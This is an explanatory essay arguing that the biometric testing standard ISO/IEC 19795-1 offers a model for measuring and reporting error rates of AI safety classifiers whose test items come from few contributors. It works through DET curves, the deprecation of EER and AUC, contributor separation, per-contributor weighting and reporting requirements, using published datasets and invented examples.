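# Biometric testing standards as a model for reporting AI safety classifiers tested on few contributors

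## How is a safety classifier tested, and where do small groups of contributors come in?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an output, a recording or another model's internal state for harm, so that a developer can flag or block whatever scores high. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Before relying on a classifier, a developer needs to measure how often it is wrong by testing it on items that already have correct labels. For some kinds of harm, only a few people can supply those items. Writing a realistic question about enhancing a virus takes a virologist, and researchers often ask clinicians to write the messages of a suicidal patient because the real ones are too sensitive to share.

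Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, voice, fingerprint or iris, has a similar difficulty because its tests depend on recruiting people, which is expensive. The field has an international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1. The current edition, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), covers how to collect test data, which error rates to compute and how to report them. It also bars anyone whose data helped to develop a system from taking part in its test. ISO/IEC have marked the standard for revision and are preparing a draft successor. The standard covers only biometric systems, so applying its conventions to safety classifiers is a proposal by analogy.

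### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier gives each item a number, its score, here between 0 and 1. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. These are invented scores for ten prompts:

| Prompts | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Five harmful | 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.58, 0.35 |
| Five harmless | 0.71, 0.44, 0.30, 0.15, 0.06 |

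With the threshold at 0.50, the classifier flags four of the five harmful prompts, missing the one at 0.35, and wrongly flags the harmless prompt at 0.71. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful prompts it misses, is 20%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless prompts it flags, is also 20%. No threshold classifies all ten prompts correctly, because one harmless prompt scores higher than three harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive but increases the FNR to 60%. Lowering it to 0.33 catches every harmful prompt but increases the FPR to 40%. A threshold together with its two error rates is called an operating point. Choosing one requires deciding whether a missed threat or a needless block is worse, which can't be determined from the scores.

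Either rate alone can mislead badly. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested the health company Verily's filter for detecting mental-health crises on 900 crisis messages and 900 ordinary ones. The filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, an FNR of 1.0% and an FPR of 0.8%. On the same messages, OpenAI's general moderation model raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises.

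Each of those results is one operating point. To see the whole range, a tester computes both rates at every threshold and plots them. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful items caught, against the FPR. The three thresholds above give the (FPR, TPR) points (0%, 40%), (20%, 80%) and (40%, 100%). The DET (detection error trade-off) curve plots the FNR instead of the TPR, so the same thresholds give (0%, 60%), (20%, 20%) and (40%, 0%). Since the TPR is 1 minus the FNR, the DET curve is the ROC curve flipped vertically, and ISO/IEC merged the two under the name DET in the 2021 edition.

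In practice, the axes differ. On linear axes, Verily's filter would be a dot in the corner, hard to tell from any other filter with low error rates, so most DET plots use scales that stretch out the low end. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, the step from 1% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the step from 10% to 1%. However, a logarithmic scale cannot show an error rate of exactly zero, which small tests easily produce. Two of the three points above would be missing from the plot for this reason.

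Researchers often summarize the curve with one number. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are equal, which is 20% in the table. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, counting ties as half, which is 0.84 here. Both are common in the safety literature, but ISO/IEC deprecated them as summary figures.

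### What a biometric test compares

A biometric system has to record a person before it can recognise them, a step called enrolment. The system captures a sample, such as a few seconds of speech, extracts features that are distinctive of the speaker and stable from one recording to the next, checks the quality, and stores the result as that person's reference. When someone later claims to be that person, the system captures a new sample, extracts the features again and compares them with the reference. This produces a comparison score, which is higher for a closer resemblance, and the system accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold.

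To test such a system, experimenters recruit a group of people, enrol them, and collect further samples from them later. ISO/IEC calls each person a test subject and the whole group the test crew. A mated comparison checks a person's new sample against their own reference and should produce a match. A non-mated comparison checks it against someone else's reference and should not. The false non-match rate is the share of mated comparisons that the system rejects, and the false match rate is the share of non-mated comparisons that it accepts. Moving the threshold through all the scores traces a DET curve, as it did with the ten prompts. ISO/IEC defines the DET for any "binary classification system", so the definition applies to safety classifiers without changes.

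The rest of the vocabulary lines up roughly as follows.

| Biometric test | Test of a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Test subject | Contributor: a person who supplied test or training items |
| Test crew | All the contributors to the test set |
| Sample | Prompt, output or recording |
| Stored reference | Usually nothing |
| Mated comparison | Scoring a harmful item |
| Non-mated comparison | Scoring a harmless item |
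| False non-match | Missing a harmful item (false negative) |
| False match | Flagging a harmless item (false positive) |

The last two rows pair false matches with false positives, and false non-matches with false negatives, because the errors in each pair have the same statistical form. Their consequences pair the other way round. At a door with face recognition, a false match lets an intruder in, while a false non-match keeps an employee out. With a safety classifier, a false negative lets harm through, while a false positive annoys an innocent user. Biometric testers often fix the false match rate at a low level, such as 1 in 10,000, and then look at the other error rate. Anyone who applies this practice to a safety classifier has to decide whether to fix the false positive rate, which is the statistical counterpart of the false match rate, or the false negative rate, which measures the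 dangerous error.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

The biggest difference between biometric systems and safety classifiers is that classifiers have no reference sample to compare against. A biometric score compares two samples, which may come from two people or the same person, while a classifier scores a single item. Most safety classifiers also enrol nobody, so some of the standard's measures, such as the share of people who fail to enrol, don't apply to them. This is true even of detectors of fake voices, which judge whether a recording is synthetic, not whose voice it is.

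A biometric test also yields more scores per sample than a classifier test. Suppose 40 people enrol and later supply 50 samples each. An experimenter can compare each of the 2,000 samples with its owner's reference and with the 39 others, which yields 2,000 mated and 78,000 non-mated comparisons, though ISO/IEC cautioned that the 78,000 are not statistically independent. A classifier test with 2,000 prompts yields only 2,000 scores.

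Testers should take account of who wrote each prompt, even though the classifier does not, because people repeat themselves. A virologist who writes forty prompts will probably return to the same organisms, phrasing and level of detail, and a classifier that catches one of those prompts is more likely to catch the others. ISO/IEC made the equivalent point about biometric samples when it said that ten pairs of samples from each of 100 people do not give the same certainty as one pair from each of 1,000. That reasoning requires only that one person's items resemble each other, so it applies to classifiers even though they have no enrolled reference. Figures for faces or fingerprints cannot establish how strong the resemblance is among prompts.

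The comparison with biometrics is weaker on ground truth. There is a fact about whether two fingerprints come from the same finger, although testers can record it wrongly. ISO/IEC listed mistyped PINs and wrong fingers among the causes, and warned that such mistakes can easily outnumber the system's own errors. In unsupervised tests of live systems, it can also be hard to establish who was there. Labelling harm, by contrast, requires judgement, and competent judges differ. Clinicians who reviewed 794 messages from an NVIDIA safety dataset for Nelson and colleagues reversed 55 of the labels. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters agreed exactly on only 41 of 94 mental-health messages, though they were rarely more than one severity level apart. The labels can also come from even fewer people than the items do. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), one psychiatrist wrote the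 severity scheme and labelled all 516 posts, with two colleagues as a check on reliability.

It can also be unclear whom a contributor represents. A biometric test subject presents their own face, while the person writing a harmful prompt is usually an expert pretending to be someone else. Psychologists may represent the real users of a mental-health chatbot poorly, however many psychologists take part. Sometimes there is no human author. Language models wrote all 1,800 messages in Verily's own test set, so counting its contributors would mean deciding whether a model, or a prompt given to a model, counts as one.

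### How small the groups are

Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, built a test set for safety classifiers that detect signs of danger in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Ten licensed psychologists played patients with assigned profiles, and three other psychologists labelled a subset of the conversations message by message. The resulting test set has 67 conversations containing 1,134 user messages. About 42 of these messages (3.7%) are unsafe, and at most ten people wrote them, across 17 conversations. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.982, but with so few unsafe messages, each miss moves the FNR by about 2.4 percentage points.

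Weapons prompts also come from small groups of contributors. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts with doctorates write 542 biology prompts by hand, 398 that a chatbot should refuse and 144 that it should answer. *BioTIER* tests chatbots, including any filters their providers run, rather than a stand-alone classifier's scores, but its data were produced in the same way. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, which produced more than 280,000 responses, all to prompts by the same 15 writers.

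Using a machine to expand a test set can further widen the gap between the number of contributors and the number of test items. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians wrote and reviewed 106 scenarios about teenagers in difficulty. The team turned these into 983 variants, and a language model playing the teenager turned the variants into 32,555 conversations with chatbots. The variants are useful for seeing how a chatbot's behaviour changes when the teenager pushes back or refuses help, but they do not increase the number of clinicians whose experience the scenarios draw on.

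The most lopsided case is in audio, where Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AffectDF*, tested detectors of synthetic speech on 175,468 recordings involving only eight speakers. Of these recordings, 10,108 are genuine and the rest are fakes. Four of the speakers are actors performing emotions and the other four were recorded speaking spontaneously, so any difference between acted and spontaneous speech is also a difference between two groups of four people. The training set has 86,999 recordings involving another four speakers. Mahapatra and colleagues followed biometric practice in keeping the training and test speakers separate, but their main measure was the EER, which a biometric tester following the 2021 standard would not use as the main measure.

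Other audio datasets include more speakers. ASVspoof 5, a public collection that *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) used for its experiments, has 680,774 recordings from 737 speakers in its evaluation set. The AffectDF test set has about a quarter as many recordings and about a hundredth as many speakers. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) falls between the two in number of speakers. Its genuine speech consists of 1,500 English samples from 40 speakers and 1,528 Spanish samples from 96, and it also includes 50,600 synthetic samples.

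### A dataset of 40 contributors

Real datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of contributors, so an invented example helps. Suppose 40 people each write 50 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. The test set then has 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. It has about as many contributors as the English half of VoxENES and far more harmful items than MindGuard's test set.

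Each missed prompt raises the FNR on this set by 0.05 percentage points, and missing every prompt from one contributor because of how that person writes raises it by 2.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that a classifier misses 100 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, an FNR of 5%. If the misses are spread evenly, two or three to a contributor, a different group of 40 recruited in the same way would probably also produce an FNR close to 5%. But the misses could all come from two contributors, if the classifier misses every harmful prompt they wrote and catches all those from the other 38. The FNR then depends on how many such people happened to join the group. It would have been zero with none of them and 10% with four.

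## What does the biometric testing standard require?

ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers who may join a test crew, how much of the data any one person may supply and what the tester has to disclose afterwards. Some of its provisions are requirements, while others are advice that a tester can disregard and still conform to the standard.

### From guide to standard

The rules started as a guide for testers. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) complained that two decades of technical literature contained conflicting test protocols, and that even single organisations had used a different method for each test. They based much of the first version, issued in February 2000, on two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and revised it after running their own trial of seven commercial products. Many of their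 sentences appear almost unchanged in the current standard.

The second edition replaced the first (ISO/IEC, 2006) in May 2021. According to its foreword, the main changes were updated terminology and more detail on transaction times, computing load and graphs. A draft third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2026), followed in April 2026. ISO/IEC put it to a twelve-week ballot of national standards bodies, and the public in Germany could comment on it until 15 September. The 2021 edition applies until a final version replaces it.

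### What is binding

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a contract, a law or another standard requires them. Anyone who tests a phone's biometric checks under the same series' part on mobile devices, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2019), must also meet the requirements of the general part.

To conform, a tester has to plan, run and report the test according to the requirements in clauses 7 to 12. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Clause 6, which describes biometric systems and types of test, and the annexes, which contain the statistical formulas, are not binding.

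### Three types of evaluation

The experimenter must first decide what to evaluate, which aspects of performance to measure and which of three types of evaluation suits the purpose. In a technology evaluation, the experimenter runs one or more algorithms on a fixed collection of samples, so every algorithm gets the same samples and anyone who has the collection can repeat the test. In a scenario evaluation, recruited people use a complete system in a setting that imitates the intended one. An operational evaluation measures an installed system with its actual users. It is the most realistic of the three but the hardest to repeat.

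Most of the safety tests described so far resemble technology evaluations. MindGuard's ten psychologists produced their conversations once, and any developer can now run a classifier on those conversations. In a scenario evaluation, contributors would use a chatbot with its filter switched on, and could rephrase a blocked message and try again. ISO/IEC likewise distinguished biometric scenario and operational tests, in which people see the result of each attempt, from technology evaluations, in which they do not. An operational evaluation of a classifier would use real traffic, in which most messages are unlabelled.

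For every type of test, the experimenter must list the factors that could affect performance and decide, before collecting data, whether to vary each one deliberately, hold it constant, randomise it or ignore it as negligible. For a set of prompts, these factors would include language, length and topic. Forty contributors are too few to vary many factors at once, so a developer would have to hold most of them constant and accept results that apply to fewer kinds of prompt.

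### Who may take part

Clause 7.4.2 matters most for the proposal to borrow from biometrics. Under it, the test crew "shall not" include anyone whose biometric characteristics the developers have used to develop or tune the system. The rule excludes the whole person rather than particular samples, so the test cannot use even a new photograph of someone whose old photographs trained the system.

Mansfield and Wayman had wanted algorithms tested on data that the developers had not seen, but their section on choosing volunteers has no rule against people from the development set. ISO/IEC kept the rule about unseen data as a non-binding provision in clause 6 and added the stricter rule about people as a binding requirement in clause 7.

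The standard does not define "tune". Choosing a threshold could reasonably count as tuning, because a threshold chosen to fit the scores of twenty people will probably work better for them than for strangers. On that reading, a contributor whose prompts helped set a safety classifier's threshold could not supply test prompts, even if the developer never trained on anything they wrote.

The standard says the crew "should" be demographically similar to the system's eventual users, but this is only a recommendation. ISO/IEC warned that relying on volunteers can leave out, for example, people with disabilities. Mansfield and Wayman thought testers understood so little about how demographics affect biometric systems that approximating the target population would always be a major problem. A developer testing a mental-health classifier could satisfy the binding rule with forty psychologists it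 had never used before, even if they represented patients poorly.

### Which people have to be separate?

Calling for "separate enrolment and test populations" conflates several rules about different groups of people, one of which requires overlap. The table shows how many comparisons or searches 40 people can provide under each arrangement if each participant supplies one sample after enrolment.

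| Arrangement | Mated | Non-mated |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 enrol and return | 40 comparisons | 1,560 comparisons |
| 20 go to development; the other 20 enrol and return | 20 comparisons | 380 comparisons |
| Identification, with 30 enrolled and 10 not | 30 searches | 10 searches |
| Identification, with a jack-knife | 40 searches | 40 searches |
| Dependent references, with a jack-knife | 40 comparisons | 1,560 comparisons |
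| Dependent references, with the crew split 20/20 | 20 comparisons | 400 comparisons |

**Enrolment and recognition.** A mated comparison needs two samples from the same person, so the people who enrol have to come back. If different people supplied the later samples, the experimenter would have no mated comparisons and could not measure the false non-match rate. The experimenter must separate the two sessions by an interval that matches the intended use, because faces and voices change. Mansfield and Wayman suggested allowing at least the time that the body part takes to heal, which is two to three weeks for fingerprints. For faces they suggested a month or two, to allow for hair growing back after a haircut.

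If all 40 people return and each gives one new sample, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 non-mated comparisons. In the part of the standard on mobile devices, ISO/IEC counted only 780 for 40 people because it counted each pair once. If five people drop out after enrolling, 35 mated and 35 × 39 = 1,365 non-mated comparisons remain, because the new samples can still be compared with the missing five people's references.

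The people whose data is used for development must differ from the people in the test. A vendor has usually developed the system on other people's data, which leaves all 40 crew members free for the test. If the team needs 20 of them for development, only the other 20 can be tested, and they provide 20 mated and 20 × 19 = 380 non-mated comparisons. Halving the number of people tested halves the mated comparisons and cuts the non-mated comparisons by about three quarters.

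An identification system searches the whole database for a person instead of checking a claimed identity. It makes a false positive when it returns a name for someone who is not enrolled, so ISO/IEC required identification tests to include non-enrolled people. People who tried to enrol and failed don't count as non-enrolled. In a test with 30 enrolled people and 10 non-enrolled people, only the searches for those 10 can reveal a false positive.

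If the system has stored everyone's samples, the experimenter can use what ISO/IEC called a jack-knife to test each member of the same crew as someone who isn't enrolled. With a crew of 40, the experimenter enrols 39 people, searches for the one left out, and repeats this until each person has been left out once.

In most systems, enrolling one person does not affect anyone else's reference. An eigenface system is an exception because it derives a set of basis images from all the enrolled faces and describes each face as a mixture of them, so each new face changes every other person's reference. Real impostors are typically not enrolled, so their faces have not affected the references. When references depend on each other in this way, comparing an enrolled person's sample with other people's references would therefore bias the false match rate, and ISO/IEC recommended leaving such comparisons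 out.

Clause 8.4.11 gives two ways of replacing them. With the jack-knife, the experimenter again enrols everyone but one person, compares that person's sample with each of the 39 references, and repeats this with each person left out in turn. The 40 rounds produce 1,560 non-mated comparisons, as many as a system with independent references would yield. The simpler method is to divide the crew at random. Twenty enrolled people provide the mated comparisons, and the other 20 provide 20 × 20 = 400 non-mated ones. ISO/IEC described this as a less efficient use of the data, and for a crew of 40 it yields only about a quarter as many non-mated comparisons as the jack-knife.

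Most safety classifiers enrol nobody, so only the separation of development from test applies to them. Classifiers that keep a store of known harmful prompts and score new prompts by their resemblance to it are a partial exception. If a contributor's own prompts are in the store, the classifier may catch that person's other prompts more easily than a stranger's. A developer could deal with this as the jack-knife does, by removing each contributor's prompts from the store before scoring that person's other prompts.

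The biometric jack-knife rebuilds only the references and leaves the algorithm unchanged, so it could not make a test valid if the test crew had helped to train the algorithm. It resembles leave-one-contributor-out cross-validation, a common procedure in machine learning, but that procedure trains a new classifier each time. With 40 contributors, a developer trains on 39, tests on the fortieth, and repeats this until each contributor has been left out once. This produces 40 classifiers, and the error rate describes the training method, not any one classifier that the developer might release.

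### How much each person may contribute

Clause 8.4.1.1 requires the sampling plan to prevent a small group of "excessively frequent, but unrepresentative subjects" from dominating the data, but sets no numerical limit. Suppose 38 contributors each wrote 25 of the 2,000 harmful prompts in the invented dataset, and the other two each wrote 525. If the classifier misses 2% of the prompts from the 38 and 20% of those from the other two, it misses 229 in all, 210 of them from those two people, for an FNR of 11.5%.

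When people have made different numbers of attempts, ISO/IEC suggested weighting each person's errors in inverse proportion to that number. This is the same as averaging the individual error rates, which gives 2.9% here. Weighting is optional, but testers who use it must report the method. Neither figure is inherently correct. If a large share of the people whose text the classifier will process write like the two prolific contributors, 2.9% is too low.

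Under a related rule, a biometric tester may enrol several fingers from one person as if they were separate identities, but must not count them as different people when working out statistical significance. By the same reasoning, a psychologist who plays six patients is still one contributor, because the same person chose the words, even if the profiles add variety.

ISO/IEC also required experimenters to make non-mated comparisons under the same conditions as mated ones. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to collect harmless and harmful prompts in the same way, preferably from the same people. If virologists write the harmful prompts and the harmless ones come from ordinary chat logs, a classifier can score well by recognising how virologists write.

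Conditions can also change during data collection. ISO/IEC cited a speech collection called KING, for which someone had to take the recording equipment apart about halfway through. They reassembled it from the original wiring diagram, but its frequency response had shifted slightly, which complicated later analysis. Rewording the instructions to contributors after the first twenty have finished could cause a similar problem in a set of prompts.

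### Synthetic samples

Mansfield and Wayman did not accept artificial images, including new images made by altering real ones, as best practice. By 2021 ISO/IEC allowed them, but the tester must justify their use, describe how they were made and report their results separately from those for real samples. If some results combine the two, the tester must describe the mixture.

These conditions are there because synthetic samples, while giving the experimenter more control, are likely to be less faithful to real use. They can also bias a test for or against any system that models samples in the same way as the program that generated them. This concern also applies to prompts, because a classifier built on one language model might be unusually accurate or inaccurate on prompts generated by that model.

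Some safety datasets would be awkward to report under this rule. SAFE-Teen could report results for the clinicians' 106 scenarios separately from those for the 983 variants, but a language model played the teenager in the conversations, so arguably none of them is fully human. Verily's test set has no human-written messages to report separately, so only the duties to justify and describe the method would apply. In tests of synthetic speech detectors, the fakes are what the detector is supposed to find, not substitutes for human recordings, so it would make sense to apply the rule only to the genuine speech.

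### Throwing data away

Testers may discard samples, by hand or automatically, only under formal criteria that they set in advance, and they must report the criteria and the number of samples excluded. The standard's example is a rule to exclude any fingerprint with a captured area below 0.25 cm². Under clause 8.4.8, the reasons for exclusion also must not depend on the comparison scores.

The ban on using scores stops developers from making a result look better by rechecking only the errors. Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the developer rereads those 100, decides that 30 were never really harmful and drops them. The FNR falls from 5% to 3.6%. But if 30% of the 1,900 prompts that the classifier caught are equally doubtful, dropping those as well would leave 70 misses among 1,400 prompts, which is 5% again. Selective rereading is a bigger danger for safety classifiers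 than for fingerprints because judgements of harm are so often debatable.

ISO/IEC recommended checking outlying scores for labelling errors. It also recommended basing corrections on independent records, not solely on the output of the algorithm under test, and warned that removing scores "will lead to external criticism". A developer could do something similar by having someone relabel a random sample of prompts without seeing the scores.

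Data can also go missing before anyone decides to exclude it. Some biometric software records an attempt only if it matches the enrolled reference, which makes the false non-match rate look too low. In that case ISO/IEC required testers to record the failures by hand. A company that stores only the messages its classifier flags has the same problem, because it has no record of the messages the classifier missed.

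### What the tester must report

Clause 12.1 has a table of details that must accompany the error rates. The right-hand column below is a suggested translation for safety classifiers.

| Mandatory in a biometric report | Possible equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| The system, including its algorithms and hardware | The classifier's version, and any other filters running with it |
| Who ran the test, where and when | The same |
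| Type of evaluation | Fixed test set, recruited users or live traffic |
| Number of people, visits per person and attempts per visit | Number of contributors, sessions and items per contributor |
| The crew's demographics, recruitment and training, and how far it mirrored the target population | Contributors' professions and languages, how the developer found and instructed them, and how far they resemble real users |
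| Test environment | The chatbot or writing tool that contributors used |
| Time between enrolment and recognition | Usually none |
| Thresholds during the test, and the recommended ones if different | The same |
| Control of factors that affect performance | Handling of language, length and topic |
| Test procedures, and any abnormal cases left out | Labelling procedure, and any items left out |

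Most of this would take a developer little effort, and the fourth row would be the most useful for small groups. A reader who knows that a test set has 1,134 messages learns much more from also knowing that ten people wrote them. The fifth row partly makes up for the weak rule on representativeness, since a tester who recruits an atypical crew must at least disclose it.

Two items in the table are optional: any deviation from the guidelines, which the accompanying text recommends explaining, and the uncertainty in the results. Making the uncertainty optional is odd, because clause 9.11 states that the tester "shall" estimate it, and the clause on test size repeats the requirement. Read literally, the clauses are consistent, because the tester must estimate the uncertainty but does not have to report it.

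The mandatory details leave a serious gap when the crew is small. In the invented dataset, they would be identical whether the misses were spread evenly or all came from two contributors. A chart of each person's error rate would distinguish the two cases, but ISO/IEC said only that such charts "can be useful". An uncertainty estimate that accounted for who wrote each prompt would also differ sharply between the two cases, so a version of the table for safety classifiers would have to make the uncertainty row mandatory.

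## What do equal error rate and AUC measure, and why does the standard deprecate them?

The ISO/IEC standard lists the details that must accompany a biometric system's error rates and limits how far a tester may condense those rates. Clause 12.2 deprecates two figures common in safety research, the equal error rate (EER) and the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

### Calculating the EER

In the earlier example of ten invented prompts, the harmful ones scored 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.35, and the harmless ones scored 0.71, 0.44, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.06. To find the EER, a tester tries each score as the threshold, from highest to lowest. A threshold of 0.92 catches one harmful prompt and flags no harmless ones, so the FNR is 80% and the FPR is 0%. Each lower threshold either catches another harmful prompt or adds a false positive. At 0.58 both rates are 20%, so the EER is 20%.

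Often no threshold makes the two rates exactly equal. Suppose the harmless prompt at 0.44 had scored 0.58 instead, tying with a harmful one. A threshold of 0.66 would then give an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 40%, while the next one down, 0.58, would give 40% and 20%. The equal error rate is usually estimated by drawing a straight line between those two points on the DET curve and finding where the rates are equal, which is 30% here. Using the convex hull of the ROC curve, the tightest outward-bulging line around its points, gives 24% instead. A developer could achieve either figure on average by making some choices at random. Tossing a coin to decide whether to flag each prompt that scores exactly 0.58 gives 30%. Using a threshold of 0.35 with 60% probability and 0.81 otherwise gives 24%.

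The three sample programs in ISO/IEC's annex on plotting DET curves each treat this tie differently. The MATLAB program goes through the sorted scores one at a time and takes the harmless prompt in a tied pair first, which adds a point to the curve where both error rates are 20%. The Python program takes the harmful prompt first and adds a point where both are 40%. No threshold produces either point, because any threshold flags both of the tied prompts or neither. The R program counts tied scores together, so it adds neither point. Ties are rare among scores with many decimal places but common when a language model rates prompts from 1 to 10. A tester who reports an EER for such a classifier should explain how the software handled ties.

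### Calculating the AUC

The AUC comes from comparing every harmful item with every harmless one and counting how often the harmful item scores higher. In the original example, five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The prompts at 0.92 and 0.81 outscore all five harmless ones, those at 0.66 and 0.58 outscore four each, and the one at 0.35 outscores three. That is 21 of 25, or 0.84. With the tie at 0.58, the total would be 20.5 and the AUC 0.82, because a tied pair counts as half. For m harmful and n harmless items:

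AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (m × n)

The numerator is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The fraction equals the area under the ROC curve if the tester joins the curve's points with straight lines.

A program can rank the scores from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the harmful items and subtract m(m + 1)/2, where m is the number of harmful items. This avoids going through every pair, of which the invented dataset of 40 contributors has four million. Without the tie, the five harmful prompts have ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. These add up to 36, and subtracting 15 leaves 21, as before.

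Both figures depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score would change neither.

### Two classifiers with the same EER and AUC

When the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, equal error rate and AUC have simple formulas. Let the harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the harmful scores mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Let d = μ₁ − μ₀, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

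Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, defined a detector's miss rate at a threshold t as the share of positive scores at or below t, and its false alarm rate as the share of negative scores above t. For normal scores, this makes the FNR Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁) and the FPR Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀). The two are equal when t = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀)/(σ₀ + σ₁), and substituting that threshold into either expression gives

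EER = Φ(−d / (σ₀ + σ₁))

For the AUC, subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one. The difference is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √(σ₀² + σ₁²), and the AUC is the chance that it is positive:

AUC = Φ(d / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

Now consider two invented classifiers, A and B, whose harmless scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A's harmful scores have mean 1.581 and standard deviation 0.5, while B's have mean 3.162 and standard deviation 2. For the EER, 1.581/1.5 and 3.162/3 are both 1.054, so each classifier has an EER of 14.6%. For the AUC, 1.581/√1.25 and 3.162/√5 are both 1.414, so each has an AUC of 0.921. But they catch very different shares of the harmful items at most thresholds:

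| FPR | Harmful items A catches | Harmful items B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 7% | 66% |
| 5% | 45% | 78% |
| 14.6% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 93% | 88% |
| 34% | 99% | 92% |

B's scores for harmful items vary widely. Many are far above almost all harmless scores, but some are as low as a typical harmless score. A's scores for harmful items cluster around 1.581. About one harmless item in 18 scores higher than that, so a threshold high enough to keep false positives rare misses nearly all harmful items.

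The two classifiers match because the EER and AUC treat the two kinds of error symmetrically, so they are the same for a DET curve and its mirror image. Halving all of B's scores gives harmless scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 and harmful scores with a standard deviation of 1, with means 1.581 apart. That is A with the two spreads swapped, so B's DET curve is A's with the axes exchanged. A is still the better choice if misses have to be rare, because to miss only 1% of harmful items, A has to flag 34% of the harmless ones and B has to flag 93%.

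ISO/IEC noted that when scores are roughly normal, the DET curve is roughly straight on "normal deviate" axes, which space error rates according to the normal distribution. On those axes, A's line falls two units for each unit across, and B's falls half a unit. The lines cross at their shared EER, which doesn't measure their slopes.

### What clause 12.2 says

The clause also gives the half total error rate, the average of the two error rates at one threshold, as an example of a deprecated figure. It has a similar weakness to the EER and AUC. For the ten original prompts, it is 20% at thresholds of both 0.50 and 0.33, although only the lower threshold catches every harmful prompt.

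ISO/IEC still allows testers to report a single overall figure, but they must derive it in a way that is "operationally relevant", taking account of factors such as the cost of errors and the target security level, and must report the method. Testers can easily report how they calculated an EER or AUC, but either figure seems unlikely to be operationally relevant in most applications, because the calculations include neither error costs nor a security target.

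ISO/IEC did not say why it deprecated equal error rate and AUC, but comparing A and B suggests a reason. A company that could tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless messages would want B, and neither figure would help it choose.

### The same criticism in authentication research

Researchers who study authentication (checking that users are who they say they are) had made this criticism before the 2021 edition came out. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 papers from 2016 to 2018 that proposed systems based on machine learning. Only 16 reported the ROC curve, and seven directly compared systems using summary figures derived from it.

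Sugrim and colleagues also showed how such comparisons go wrong by rebuilding published systems with real datasets, where the curves crossed too. A signature-recognition system had an EER of 18.5%, slightly better than the 19.8% of a system based on touchscreen strokes. But at an FPR of 10%, the signature system accepted only about 60% of legitimate users, compared with about 80% for the touchscreen system. A third system, based on typing rhythm, did not have the lowest EER, but it did best at an FPR of 10% and worst at FPRs of 30% or more.

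Sugrim and colleagues recommended publishing the ROC curve with a histogram of the raw scores, separated by true class and showing counts instead of percentages. This would suit small safety tests. For example, a histogram of MindGuard's roughly 42 unsafe messages would show how few there are and whether the low scores form a cluster or are a few isolated cases. They still recommended reporting the EER and AUC alongside the plots so that readers could compare the results with earlier papers.

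Eberz (2018) raised a different objection in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, expanding on a 2017 paper, *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*. The objection concerns systems that keep checking a user's identity throughout a session. If such a system wrongly accepts 10% of impostors' samples, it might still catch every impostor before long, or it might miss one impostor in ten entirely.

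Eberz measured how unevenly these errors were distributed with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all impostors succeed equally often and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all the false accepts. (Sugrim and colleagues used "Gini coefficient" for a different quantity, 2 × AUC − 1.) In one set of eye-movement recordings, adding pupil diameter as a feature reduced the EER from 19.8% to 6.9% but increased the Gini coefficient from 0.77 to 0.92. Eberz argued that adding a distinctive feature could therefore make a system less secure even as its average error fell.

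The figures for those recordings don't really support that conclusion. When the system used pupil diameter, the share of impostor–victim pairs in which it accepted every one of the impostor's samples fell from 9% to 2%, so fewer impostors went permanently undetected. The remaining errors were more concentrated, but there were far fewer of them. Eberz considered the share of such pairs too sensitive to use as a general measure, since one rejected sample is enough to exclude a pair.

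The underlying point is still sound, and it applies to safety classifiers because a user whose messages go undetected can keep sending them. But it holds for any error rate that pools people, so reporting the FNR at a fixed FPR would hide the problem just as well as the EER. Eberz considered the EER a sensible measure for one-time authentication.

### What can be said for the two figures

Kinnunen and colleagues generally favour measures that make explicit how common each class is and how serious each type of error is, but they gave several reasons for the EER's popularity. It requires neither of those assumptions and no preset threshold, and researchers use it widely to choose between models during development. Clause 12.2 is about reporting results, so developers can still use the EER or AUC to narrow down prototypes. Both figures rank two classifiers correctly when one's curve lies above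 the other's throughout, but they can mislead when the curves cross.

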